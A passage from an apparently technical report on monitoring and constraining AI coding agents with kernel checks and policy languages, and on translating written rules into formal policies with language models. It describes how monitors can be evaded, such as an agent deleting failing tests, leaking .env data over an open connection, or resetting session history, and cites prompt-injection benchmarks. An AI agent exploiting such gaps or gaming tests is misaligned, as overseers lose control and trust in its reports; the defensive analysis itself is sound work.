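### What 64 software projects ask of their agents

Before building ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 software repositories. They extracted 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were policies, and sorted the policies by what a checker would have to observe. The examples in the first two rows of the table are illustrations, and the others paraphrase rules from projects in the study.

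| What the policy concerns | Share of policies | Example | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Keep explanations short | A person or a language model |
| The contents of files | 38% | Give every function a comment | A program that analyses source code |
| A single event | 29% | Never delete files in the storage folder | A kernel check without memory |
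| Several events | 16% | Regenerate the code after changing the data schema, before committing | A kernel check that remembers earlier events |

The last two rows make up the 607 policies, or 45 per cent, that Zheng and colleagues count as enforceable at kernel hooks. A kernel could in principle check policies on file contents by inspecting the bytes as a program writes them. But judging whether a function has a proper comment requires a parser for the programming language, and existing code-analysis tools already do this well.

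The study then classified the 1,127 policies that leave some observable trace, including those on file contents, by what other information is needed to apply them. Only 26.4 per cent were self-contained, meaning the sentence itself had everything a checker needs. Another 64.2 per cent required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the tests or which folder holds generated code. The remaining 9.4 per cent depended on the task at hand. For instance, a rule that each sub-agent may write only to its assigned directory can't be applied until somebody assigns the directories.

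Nearly three quarters of the 1,127 observable policies are incomplete as written. If the same proportion holds for the 607 kernel-enforceable policies, about 160 of those would be complete, or roughly one in nine of all the policies in the study. Most of the missing knowledge, however, concerns the project and changes slowly. For example, a team can look up the test command once and use the answer for months.

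"Enforceable" here includes rules that only notify the agent of a problem. When a language model later wrote ActPlane rules for all 607 policies, 66 per cent of the resulting clauses were of this kind, and 34 per cent blocked an operation or killed a process. The theory above partly explains this, since many instructions ask the agent to do something that a kernel check can't do for it. The check can detect that the agent is about to commit without having regenerated the code, and send a reminder.

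### How far the figures carry

Two language-model agents independently cross-checked every label in the study, and human annotators reviewed 100 policies chosen at random. This is a reasonable check for frequent mistakes but a weaker one for rare mistakes, because a labelling error that affects 1% of policies has a more than one-in-three chance of being absent from the sample. The two agents may also make the same mistake, for instance about whether a rule concerns file contents or events. The people who decided which policies were enforceable were also building the enforcement system.

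The sample of 64 is small, equal to about a quarter of one per cent of the more than 27,000 repositories that Mens and Decan found with files for six major coding agents. The number of independent observations is also closer to 64 than to 1,361, because the policies in one file usually come from the same few people, and a single project can contribute as many as 66 policies. The percentages are enough to show that no one category dominates, but a difference of a few points between categories means little.

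The larger doubt is whether the rules of coding projects resemble AI safety policy. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied a much broader collection of 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. They found that security requirements appeared at a rate of only 14.5 per cent, and concluded that developers use the files mainly to make agents functional. The ActPlane rules have a similar emphasis, with about 60 per cent of their checks covering program launches, 37 per cent file writes and less than 1 per cent network operations. A policy on customer data, or on a model that must not leave its test environment, would largely concern network operations.

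It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Instruction files are written for a model, so they include advice that only a model could follow. A company's containment rules should contain less of that, which would make the 45 per cent figure too low for safety policy. But companies also have policies about purpose, such as a ban on helping with surveillance, and a kernel can do very little to enforce those.

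In ActPlane's trial on a benchmark of 361 workplace safety tasks, 58 task descriptions (16 per cent) named no behaviour that an operating system could observe. This is close to the 17 per cent for reasoning and style in the coding projects. But the benchmark's designers chose tasks with harmful side effects, so these tasks are more likely to involve observable behaviour than the rules in a company's policy handbook.

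### The two rules classified

The rule "Data read from .env must not reach the network" is a safety property if "data" means anything a process sends after reading the file or receiving data from a process that has read it. In the study's terms, the rule then concerns several events, the read and the later connection. It is nearly self-contained because it names the file and the forbidden destination, though an exception for the application's own use of the keys would need project context. If "data" means any information about the passwords, the rule is a hyperproperty, and a kernel can only approximate it.

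"Run the full test suite before committing" is also a safety property when restated as a ban on committing without a successful test run since the last code change. It too concerns several events, and it needs project context to identify the full suite. A requirement that the agent run the tests at some point would be a liveness property, like the incident report.

Restating a requirement as a kernel rule doesn't remove the limits on what the kernel can observe. A kernel can record that the test program exited with code zero, but if the agent has deleted the failing tests, the exit code is still zero and the commit goes through. Catching this requires another rule about who may change the test files, or a reviewer who reads the changes.

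### Can the kernel decide alone?

Errico's AARM specification sorts actions by whether judging them requires context from the session. Forbidden actions, such as connecting to a known malicious server, are always wrong, so a fixed rule can stop them. Other actions have to be judged by the session so far, which may show that a normally permitted action is suspicious or that a normally prohibited one is what the user asked for. If there is too little context to decide, the system should suspend the action until more is available.

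In this scheme, a kernel monitor scores highest of four designs on resistance to bypassing, ahead of a network gateway, code inside the agent's software, and vendor-provided hooks. It scores lowest on context, with a rating of "None". Errico concludes that a kernel-only monitor can enforce the forbidden category but cannot make the context-dependent decisions, and that vendors must not claim compliance with the specification based on such a monitor alone. The kernel should serve as a backstop behind a layer that can interpret the actions.

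Errico bases this argument on design, without experimental evidence. Errico goes too far in writing that a kernel-only deployment can't evaluate whether a combination of actions breaks a policy, because a kernel program with labels can recognise some combinations, such as reading `.env` and then opening a connection.

In Errico's own example, which is harder, an agent queries a customer database and then emails the result to an outsider. If the company owns both the database and the mail server, the kernel detects two connections to approved machines, but not the recipient's address, which is inside the second, probably encrypted, connection. The kernel can track a combination of actions as long as it can distinguish the objects involved.

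Otherwise the two works disagree less than they seem to. ActPlane also assumes that a policy's context lies with the agent, not the operating system. It has that context written into the rule beforehand, so the kernel can apply the rule without interpreting it. This suits the 64.2 per cent of observable policies that require knowledge of the project, because the facts exist before the agent starts.

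Errico's objection is strongest for decisions that depend on what happens during the session, such as whether the user has just approved a deletion. The closest equivalent among the coding rules is the 9.4 per cent that need task context. An office assistant that reads mail, moves files and sends messages for several people would probably face such decisions far more often.

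## Policy languages and what each can express

A written rule becomes enforceable once someone restates it in a formal language, and the formal rule can refer only to things the language has terms for. Some languages have terms for files and network ports but not for earlier events, so they can't fully express either of this report's two running examples. Others let a rule refer to what the agent did an hour ago or where a piece of data came from, which makes their rules more useful but harder to analyse.

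The languages also apply at different levels. SELinux, Landlock, ClawLess and ActPlane govern operations on files, processes and sockets. Cedar, Rego, FORGE, Sapien and Dogwood usually evaluate tool calls or other requests that the surrounding software passes to them, so they depend on that software to report what happened.

### Fixed permissions

SELinux's main mechanism is type enforcement, in which the labels on processes and files are called types. An illustrative policy for a coding agent might contain these lines:

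```
allow agent_t project_t:file { open read write };
allow agent_t http_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
```

In SELinux, one rule can let an agent use the project's files, and another can let it connect to web ports. SELinux refuses anything that no rule allows, so if `.env` has its own type and no rule gives the agent access to that type, the agent can use the web but can't read the passwords in `.env`. The administrator could instead let the agent read `.env` and block its web access, but can't write the rule "the agent may connect until it reads `.env`".

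SELinux can approximate this rule, because a process can change type when it starts a particular program. Programs that need `.env` could run under a type that has no network access and can't write to files the agent can read. The administrator then has to know in advance which programs need the passwords.

Landlock has no separate policy text. A program fills in a structure and passes it to the kernel, as in this illustrative rule, which allows outgoing TCP connections to port 443:

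```
struct landlock_net_port_attr rule = {
    .allowed_access = LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_TCP,
    .port = 443,
};
```

A process can add restrictions as it runs, so a cooperative program could read `.env` and then give up network access. But the program has to take that step itself, and if a hidden instruction in a file hijacks the agent first, the agent can skip it.

Neither language can express the rule about tests, because neither has a permission that depends on how another program ended.

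### Attributes of a request

Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, describes a request by its principal (who is asking), action, resource and context. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) lists role-based and attribute-based access control among its uses, which means that a rule can depend on a user's job or on properties of the request. An illustrative version of the tests rule is:

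```
permit (principal, action == Action::"commit", resource)
when { context.testsPassed };
```

Cedar refuses a request unless some `permit` rule applies, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`. It evaluates each request separately. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before. Other software therefore has to check whether the tests have passed and set `testsPassed`. An auditor can read the policy in a few seconds but has to examine that software to learn what `testsPassed` means.

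Cedar can also work closer to the operating system. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a runtime for scripts written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the system. A script can access the system only through operations the runtime provides, and the runtime checks each one against a Cedar policy. Cedar policies can therefore control individual operations within a script, but only if the script is written in Rhai.

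Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, can also compare a request with stored data. This illustrative rule allows connections to hosts on an approved list:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "connect"
    some host in data.approved_hosts
    input.host == host
}
```

The rule's body is true if some value of `host` makes every line true. A Rego rule could depend on the agent's past actions if a service recorded them and loaded them into `data`. However, Rego has no operator for "since the last edit", so the rule would have to compare event times explicitly. Rego also forbids rules that refer to themselves, although a built-in function can follow links through a graph.

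### Derived facts

Rules that refer to themselves are useful for tracking influence. Suppose an agent reads a password and summarises it in a message to a second agent, which then sends an email. The email depends on the message, which depends on the password. A rule about the email has to follow such a chain whatever its length.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog for this. Their system, FORGE, which first circulated as PCAS, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph whose edges show which events may have influenced which others. Datalog rules derive new facts from the recorded ones. A small change to a published FORGE policy gives an illustrative version of the `.env` rule:

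```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event carries a secret if it is a sensitive input, here a read of `.env`, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret. FORGE denies any external send that carries a secret. The published policy is more lenient and blocks such a send only if untrusted input has also influenced it.

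Datalog can also express the tests rule, again in an illustrative version:

```
Before(e, a) :- DependsOn(a, e).
Before(e, a) :- DependsOn(a, m), Before(e, m).
Stale(t, a)  :- TestsPassed(t), Edit(e), Before(e, a), not Before(e, t).
Fresh(a)     :- TestsPassed(t), Before(t, a), not Stale(t, a).
Deny(a)      :- Commit(a), not Fresh(a).
```

A test result is stale for a commit if some edit came before the commit but not before the result. The commit needs at least one result that isn't stale. `not` means that FORGE can't derive the fact, so a fact counts as false if its record is missing. If FORGE fails to record an edit, a test result from before that edit still looks fresh.

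The graph may also contain more dependencies than exist. FORGE treats each message from a model as dependent on the entire history the model received. Once an agent has read `.env`, every later email it sends counts as carrying the secret, even if its content is unrelated. A second agent that has received nothing from the first can still send email.

A more detailed rule can block less legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office and banking tasks with planted attacks, to compare FORGE's policy with one based on information-flow control. Attack success rates were similar, but agents completed 62.5 per cent of harmless tasks under FORGE's policy and 33.2 per cent under the information-flow policy. They completed 83.7 per cent when the only defence was a prompt that repeated the user's request.

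### Sequences of calls

FORGE's policies usually list what an agent may not do. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes every sequence of tool calls that a task may require. Its example is a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools must include the one that sends money, which leaves a hijacked agent free to pay anyone. Fixed limits on the recipient don't help either, because nobody knows the recipient until the agent has read the transactions.

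A Sapien policy is a regular expression, a pattern normally used for matching text, with tool calls in place of letters. A dot means "then", a plus sign "or", and an asterisk "any number of times". Under `read_inbox . send_email`, the agent can send an email only after it has read the inbox. Two bars, `||`, let the steps of two subtasks interleave while each subtask keeps its own order. The policy can also save a call's result under a name and use it to check the arguments of a later call. An illustrative version of the tests rule is:

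```
(read_file + edit_file + run_tests)* . run_tests@t . read_file*
    . git_commit(message=PREDICATE(tests_ok))

def tests_ok(message):
    return t.result.exit_code == 0
```

The agent may read, edit and test any number of times. Before it commits, it has to run the tests once more, and it may only read files between that run and the commit. `@t` saves the result of that run, and the Python function `tests_ok` checks that it succeeded. If the agent edits a file after the tests and tries to commit without rerunning them, Sapien refuses the commit because the pattern doesn't include that sequence. The pattern permits only one commit and no tools beyond these four, because its author has to anticipate every legitimate step.

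Two further features cover cases that a pattern written in advance can't. If a user asks for "the tasks on my TODO list", the policy can contain a hole that a language model fills with a more detailed policy after the agent has fetched the list. The policy can also include a predicate that a model evaluates as true or false, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A deceived model can approve a bad summary, but it can't change the email's recipient, because the rest of the policy still applies.

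Tiffany and colleagues tested how much such policies prevent when an attacker fully controls the agent and can have it make any call. They assumed that the answer to every yes-or-no question would be "yes" and that any hole filled from data the attacker controls would permit everything. They then checked whether the policy still allowed a sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

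| Test | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks, four models | 23–35% | 62–85% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, one model | 32% | 65% |

Toolathlon's tasks are longer and can take dozens of steps. The researchers wrote its attack goals themselves and aimed them at tools that the task needs. A tool list has to permit those tools, so it does much worse on Toolathlon than on AgentDojo.

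These results are good evidence that memory of earlier events matters, but they don't separate its effect from that of limits on arguments. The tool list has neither. Some of Sapien's advantage comes from fixed limits that need no memory, such as allowing writes only to one named file. A policy with limits on arguments but no memory would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

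Most of the remaining attacks depended on meaning. In one Toolathlon example, the task was to save a walking route in a file, and the attacker's goal was to send a student through dangerous construction zones. Sapien can check that the agent writes to the right file, but its fixed checks can't determine whether the route is safe.

On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien's protection finished only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. The main drawback was the time needed to write the policy, which ranged from 43 to 100 seconds per task.

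Sapien governs tool calls, so its results don't carry over to kernel checks. The researchers blocked a Toolathlon Python tool that could run arbitrary code, and required policies to limit which terminal commands the agent could run. A coding agent usually needs to run arbitrary code, but Sapien would treat the agent's call to `./build.sh` as a single step, whatever the script does.

### Time

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines rules about system objects with rules about the future. Each rule applies to a scope, which is a level of trust. The `Sandbox` scope covers scripts the agent has downloaded, `Agent` covers the agent itself, and `Monitor` covers the software that enforces the policy.

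P(e, s) is the set of permissions that scope s has on an entity e, such as a file or socket. There are five permissions:

- `Read` and `Write` have their usual meanings, and on a socket they mean receiving and sending.
- `Append` allows additions without overwriting.
- `Visible` lets a scope refer to an entity without seeing its contents, so that an agent can use a password it can't read.
- `NoExecute` forbids running the entity as a program.

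`NoExecute` is odd because it takes an ability away. The reason is that a trusted scope should be able to do more to files but should run less unknown code. Stating the permission negatively lets a single rule order the scopes:

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

A less trusted scope can never have a permission that a more trusted one lacks. A policy gives the agent `NoExecute` on everything, which forces scripts to run in the sandbox.

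With fixed permissions, ClawLess would face the same choice as SELinux between access to the file and access to the network. Lu and colleagues therefore add temporal logic, in which □ means "in all future states". Let e_f be a sensitive file and e_s an outbound socket:

Read ∈ P(e_f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬ Write ∈ P(e_s, Agent)

If the agent reads the file at time t, it may never write to the socket again. This is a version of the first running rule when e_f is `.env`. It also covers connections the agent opened before it read the file, since sending over them counts as writing. Because of how scopes are ordered, the agent's sandboxed scripts must also lose permission to write to the socket.

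However, the rule permanently blocks network access for the whole `Agent` scope, even if only one program read the file. The model can't express the tests rule as it stands, because it has no term for a program's exit code. Its other temporal operator, ◇, means "in some future state". Rules that use it to demand an action would be liveness properties, which a monitor can't enforce by refusing operations. Lu and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how often their rules would stop legitimate work.

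AWS's Dogwood extends Cedar with a `when temporal` clause that can refer to earlier tool calls and their results. InfoQ reports that Dogwood turns each clause into a field of the Cedar request and fills it in from the record of events. In effect, the clause supplies the definition that `testsPassed` lacked.

`formerly within 1h` means that an event happened in the last hour. The operator `since` is stronger. If τᵢ is the time of step i, and w is the length of the window, then

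φ since ψ holds at i ⇔ ∃ j ≤ i : τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ w, ψ holds at j, and φ holds at every k with j < k ≤ i

In words, ψ happened recently enough, and φ has been true ever since. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses this pattern to allow a money transfer only if a confirmation has come in and nothing has invalidated it since. An illustrative rule for tests has the same shape, here with shortened names:

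```
permit (principal, action == Action::"git_commit", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"edit_file"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 1h
  Action::"run_tests"::response{ eventResource: resource,
                                 output.failed: 0 }
};
```

The last condition is necessary because a `response` shows only that the tool returned successfully, and a test tool can do that while reporting 50 failed tests.

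The choice between requests and responses also matters when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ describes a rule that caps total transfers at $5,000. If the rule adds up responses, three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all go through, because none has finished when the engine checks the others. If it adds up requests, the engine refuses the third. The example rule above similarly overlooks an edit that is still in progress when the agent asks to commit.

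According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AWS's own service sets a maximum window of 24 hours and limits the history to one session. The caller supplies the session identifier, so it can start a new session with an empty history. A rule that forbids network requests after a read of `.env` would therefore lapse after a day or when the session changed. ClawLess's □ has no such limit.

A newer product applies Dogwood to actions inside scripts. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes an AWS sandbox, in developer preview for Macs, that sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints with one shared history. A rule can block web requests after the agent has read a customer file, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. But if the user grants the agent direct access to files, the operating system handles those reads and the history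 doesn't include them, so such a rule would miss the agent reading a `.env` file in a directly granted project folder.

### Information flow

ActPlane's rules track data as it moves between processes and files. A rule's source is where information originates, such as a program, a file or a network address, and everything the source may have influenced gets a label. The target is the operation the rule applies to, such as running a program or opening a connection. The effect is what happens when something with the label attempts that operation. `block` refuses the operation beforehand, `kill` ends the process afterwards, and `notify` only informs the agent. An optional gate sets a condition on earlier events or on which program started the process. The reason is a sentence sent to the agent so that it can correct its behaviour.

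Zheng and colleagues describe the `.env` rule in prose. An illustrative version that follows their grammar is:

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"

rule env-stays-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
    unless target "203.0.113.10"
    because "Data read from .env must not reach the network."
```

The label `SECRET` spreads from a process that reads `.env` to any file it then writes, and on to any process that reads that file. Programs without the label keep their network access, so a package manager that has never read the secret can still download libraries. Tracking the secret this way is much more precise than ClawLess's rule.

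The `unless` line exempts the address of the model's provider, so a harness that has read `.env` can still reach the model. The language can express the rule with or without this exception, but someone has to decide which version the policy's author wanted.

The grammar also appears to have a gap. It has operations for connecting to a network address and receiving from it, but none for sending to it. A process could open a connection, then read `.env` and send its contents over that connection without triggering this rule.

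The tests rule comes from a real project in the Go programming language. `AGENT` is the label on everything that the agent's program starts, and the comments are added here to mark the parts:

```
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"         # effect and target
    if AGENT                       # source
    unless after exec "go" "test"  # gate: the tests ran,
      exits 0                      # they succeeded,
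      since write "**/*.go"        # and no Go file changed later
    because "Run `go test ./...` before committing."  # reason
```

Without the `since` line, the gate would stay open for good after one successful test run. The two versions differ as follows, where c is the time of the commit:

Tests passed at some point: ∃ t < c : passed(t)

Tests passed since the last edit: ∃ t < c : passed(t) ∧ ∀ e < c : edit(e) ⇒ e < t

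The second formula implies the first, but the reverse isn't true, because only the second rules out edits between the tests and the commit.

Even the stronger version is looser than the written rule. According to the reason, the agent should run `go test ./...`, which tests every package in the project. But in the published grammar, a gate can check only one argument of a command, and this gate checks for `test`. It therefore appears to open for `go test ./billing`, which tests a single package, and for `go test -run NoSuchTest`, which runs no tests and still exits with code zero.

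| Before the commit, the agent | "At some point" | Published rule | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| edits code, then passes the full suite | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| passes the full suite, then edits code | Allows | Stops | Stops, if "before" means "since the last edit" |
| edits code, then passes the tests of one package | Allows | Allows | Stops |
| passes the full suite, then changes a library version in `go.mod` | Allows | Allows | Stops, if a new version counts as an edit |

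Checking for `./...` instead of `test` wouldn't help, because `go build ./...` contains that argument too. Two separate conditions, one for each argument, wouldn't help either, because two different commands could satisfy them. A team could run the full test suite from a script and name that script in the gate, as long as the agent can't edit the script. The fourth case is easier to fix, by adding a condition for `go.mod`.

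### Expressiveness and analysis

The more a rule can refer to, the harder it is to work out what a policy allows before anyone uses it. For this reason, Cedar's designers left out loops, memory of earlier requests and calls to arbitrary code. These limits let an automated tool consider every possible request at once and answer questions such as "Does the new policy allow anything that the old one refused?" The Stack describes Cedar as a balance between expressiveness, performance and the ability to analyse policies.

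According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools don't support Dogwood's temporal clauses, and AWS made Dogwood a separate language so that Cedar could keep its guarantees.

FORGE, whose policies are written in Datalog, lies in between. Evaluating a Datalog policy on a finite set of facts always finishes, in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. Palumbo and colleagues can also check a policy beforehand for contradictions and redundant rules. But these checks can miss problems when rules refer to themselves, and no program can decide in every case whether two policies with such rules are equivalent. FORGE also lets a policy call outside functions, which Datalog's guarantees don't cover.

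Sapien is the most expressive. Some related languages allow only simple comparisons of data, so that an analyser can check every case. Tiffany and colleagues instead run each check only when a call arrives, so a check can use any Python function. This makes policies harder to analyse exhaustively, as their own evaluation showed. To find out whether a policy allowed an attack, they used some automatic checks, then had a language model search for attacks, and judged the remaining cases by hand. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof that no attack exists.

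Enforcing rules in the kernel further limits what a policy language can express, because a check inside a hook can't run arbitrary Python or wait for a model's answer. ActPlane's rules are simple partly because they have to compile into small kernel programs.

A team may still be able to combine analysis with temporal rules, which depend on past events. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and in both languages a `forbid` overrides any `permit`. Suppose an analyser proves that a set of plain Cedar rules never lets an agent delete the production database. Adding temporal `forbid` rules can only reduce what the set allows, so the proof still holds, but adding a temporal `permit` could invalidate it.

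## Translating written rules with language models

People who know what a policy should require often can't write it in Rego or Datalog, so researchers have built systems that use a language model to translate it. How well these systems appear to work depends on the standard of success. The lowest standard is that the rule compiles, meaning the policy engine accepts it as valid. A higher one is that the rule gives the expected answers to a set of test requests. The highest is that it matches the intent of the written policy, allowing and refusing what the policy's writer would have. For example, a rule that refuses every request compiles and passes every test that expects a refusal, but it rarely matches what the writer intended.

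### From a sentence to a rule

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a typical pipeline for turning English access rules into Rego. A language model first picks out the policies, which here means statements about who may or may not perform an action on a resource. It replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for and splits compound sentences, so a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two policies.

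The model then breaks each policy into six parts: the decision (allow or deny), subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The pipeline compares these with a schema, the organisation's list of valid values for each part. If the subject, action or resource is missing, the pipeline stops and reports what is missing to the administrator. Otherwise the model writes the Rego code. A linter checks the code for poor style and likely mistakes, and returns any problems to the model for repair. The pipeline then compiles the code, generates tests and runs them.

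Translation of the rule "Run the full test suite before committing" could fail at the start because the rule names no subject. It does contain an action (committing), a resource (the project's history) and a condition (a successful test run). A person fills in "the agent" without noticing, but a pipeline that requires a subject may discard the sentence as not being a policy.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested their pipeline on 485 access-control statements. It rejected 96 as too ambiguous and wrote code for the other 389, of which 371 (95.3 per cent) compiled. Of the compiled policies, 82.2 per cent passed their positive tests (requests the policy should allow) and 98.9 per cent passed their negative tests (requests it should refuse). The 305 policies that passed their positive tests amount to 63 per cent of the original statements.

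The negative tests are less informative than the positive ones, because every generated policy refuses requests by default. A rule with a misspelt resource name would never apply to anything, yet it would pass the negative tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures in the positive tests to the test generator, which handles complicated conditions poorly. This is plausible, since the pass rate fell to 62.1 per cent when fixed rules generated the tests instead of a model. But the pass rates alone can't separate failures caused by bad tests from those caused by bad policies.

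### Tests that share the rule's mistakes

Prose2Policy generates both policies and tests from the same six extracted parts. Suppose a hospital's rule is "Nurses may view the records of patients assigned to them", and the model misses the words "assigned to them". The resulting policy lets every nurse view every record. One test checks that a nurse may view a record, and another checks that a porter may not. The policy passes both. A test with a nurse and a patient not assigned to that nurse would expose the mistake, but the extracted parts used to generate the tests don't include the assignment condition.

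Such tests can show that the code agrees with the extracted parts, but not that the model extracted those parts correctly from the sentence. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list independent test generation as future work.

In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write policies, and had two other models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, write requests with the expected answers. The models inferred who should have access from the code, comments and documentation of 228 public software projects, not from a written policy. The projects used Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA. The OpenFGA language derives access from relations such as "owner of" or "member of".

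| Language | Policies valid after repair | Tests on which the policy gave the expected answer | Sampled tests that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

Generating valid policies is nearly a solved problem, largely because models can use error messages from the policy language's own validator to fix mistakes. In a smaller trial, a model given these messages repaired all the invalid Cedar and OpenFGA policies and 23 of the 25 invalid Rego policies. When given three valid policies from other projects instead of the error messages, it repaired none.

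Agreement with the tests is harder to achieve and falls as decisions become more complicated. About 82 per cent of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

Even these agreement figures may overstate the policies' accuracy. When a policy disagrees with a test, a model rechecks the test against the project's files and may correct it. In a bookstore application, for example, a test expected the system to refuse a publisher named Dante who asked to view another publisher's book. A comment in the code made an exception for him, so the model changed the expected answer. That correction was right, but the model doesn't recheck tests that agree with the policy, so it misses cases where both are wrong. Separate models can also make the same mistake if it comes from evidence they share. The policy writers were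 told to follow the code where sources conflicted, so a permission bug in the code could end up in both the policy and the tests.

The human review helps, because two annotators judged 390 sampled tests against the evidence and found most of them correct, but it can't make up for missing tests. A single model's tests exercised only 51 to 78 per cent of a policy, counted in rules, relations or lines depending on the language.

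In a side experiment on 12 of the Cedar projects, policies written from code, comments and documentation together agreed with 91.9 per cent of the tests, while policies written from documentation alone agreed with 57.9 per cent. The tests came from the same combined evidence, which favours the first set of policies, but the gap suggests that much of what a project enforces never appears in its documentation.

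### Conditions that go missing

Some translation errors are common enough to look for by name. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, list four that compile without complaint:

- The model drops a qualifier such as "for their team", so the rule covers more than it should.
- It replaces a particular person with a role, so that "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
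- It translates a prohibition as a default refusal with no rule that actively denies the action. The prohibition then has no force once some other rule allows the action.
- It leaves out the default refusal. The engine then answers "undefined" to a request that no rule covers, and some software treats that answer as permission.

All four can give people access that the policy's author meant to withhold. This may go unnoticed, since users rarely complain about having too much access.

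The researchers compared a fuller version of their pipeline with a single prompt that asked the same model to translate each policy into Rego. The single prompt lost ownership conditions, such as "their own records", in 60 per cent of the policies that had one. It lost conditions on status, such as whether an order is still pending, in 44 per cent. The fuller pipeline always kept both kinds of condition.

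Part of the improvement comes from including the schema in the code-generation prompt, so that the model uses only the fields the organisation has declared. The rest comes from splitting the policy into parts and from guardrails, which are fixed checks that run after generation and don't use a model. However, a rule about departments can't be translated faithfully until somebody adds a department field to the schema.

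Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy claim that the guardrails reduced these failures to zero on their data. This contradicts their own results for prohibitions, where the pipeline got 87.5 per cent right, compared with 37.5 per cent for the single prompt. The groups may also have been very small. The percentages for ownership, status and prohibitions could come from groups of only five, nine and eight policies, in which case one more mistake would change a result considerably.

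Across all 372 policies, 50.3 per cent of the pipeline's translations compiled, satisfied the linter and passed both kinds of test, compared with 15.3 per cent for the single prompt. The pipeline repairs tests as well as code, so a pass is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it would be with a fixed set of tests.

### Reading the rule back

Two checks compare the rules with the policy text. A coverage check tests whether every clause in the policy produced a rule, and an entailment check tests whether the clause supports the rule that came from it. The nurse rule without "assigned to them" would pass a coverage check because the clause produced a rule. It should fail an entailment check because "Nurses may view records" doesn't follow from a sentence about assigned patients. The Datalog system FORGE uses both checks together with manual review, according to Yu, Kim and Choi (2026),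 in *NOMOS*.

Back-translation is one way to check entailment. It turns the formal rule back into English so that a model or a person can compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) applies back-translation to a policy standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In this system, a model fills in a form for each sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A grammar makes the model's output fit the form, and an ordinary program then compiles the forms into a policy.

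The check starts with a fixed template that writes each rule as a plain English sentence. A separate model call receives this sentence, the original sentence and the two sentences before the original. The model's output indicates whether the original states the rule with the same resource or with a broader, narrower or different one. If the rule doesn't match the original, a person reviews the rule.

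The researchers first inserted 120 errors in which a permission named too broad a resource, such as a patient's whole record where the sentence mentioned only the medical identifier. Checks on the policy's structure found 9.2 per cent of these errors. Back-translation found 90.8 per cent and wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of 610 unchanged permissions.

Real mistakes differ from planted ones. The system translated 714 sentences from requirements documents, and the researchers judged 31 of the translations wrong. Back-translation and five simple checks together sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31. Back-translation alone could not have found 18 of the 31, because the model had recorded that a system contains some item but left out the permission or duty the sentence stated, so there was no such rule to translate back. The simple checks found most of these 18 by looking in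 the original for words such as "may" and "must", or for phrases such as "is shown" and "is presented with".

The checks were weakest at catching dropped conditions. The system dropped a condition in four sentences, and the checks missed three of these errors. A rule without its condition is still worded much like the original, so a model comparing the two can easily accept it. Four cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the single-prompt results suggest that this kind of error is common.

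Another error arose in the export, after the check. NIST's Policy Machine, the program that enforces the finished policy, can't evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes", so the export kept each condition as a comment and granted the permission at all times. This made 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7 per cent) broader than the written policy.

Back-translation could not reveal this because it was done on the rules before export. The enforcement test did not reveal it either. The Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, but the researchers had worked out those answers from the compiled policy instead of the original sentences.

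Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export, which leaves out every conditional permission and lists it for the application to handle. With this export, the Policy Machine refused 23 requests that it had previously granted. Anyone translating a policy into kernel rules has the same choice when a permission depends on something the kernel can't observe, such as a user's approval. They can leave out the condition, which allows too much, or leave out the permission, which blocks legitimate work unless another component can check the condition.

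### Rules that defeat themselves

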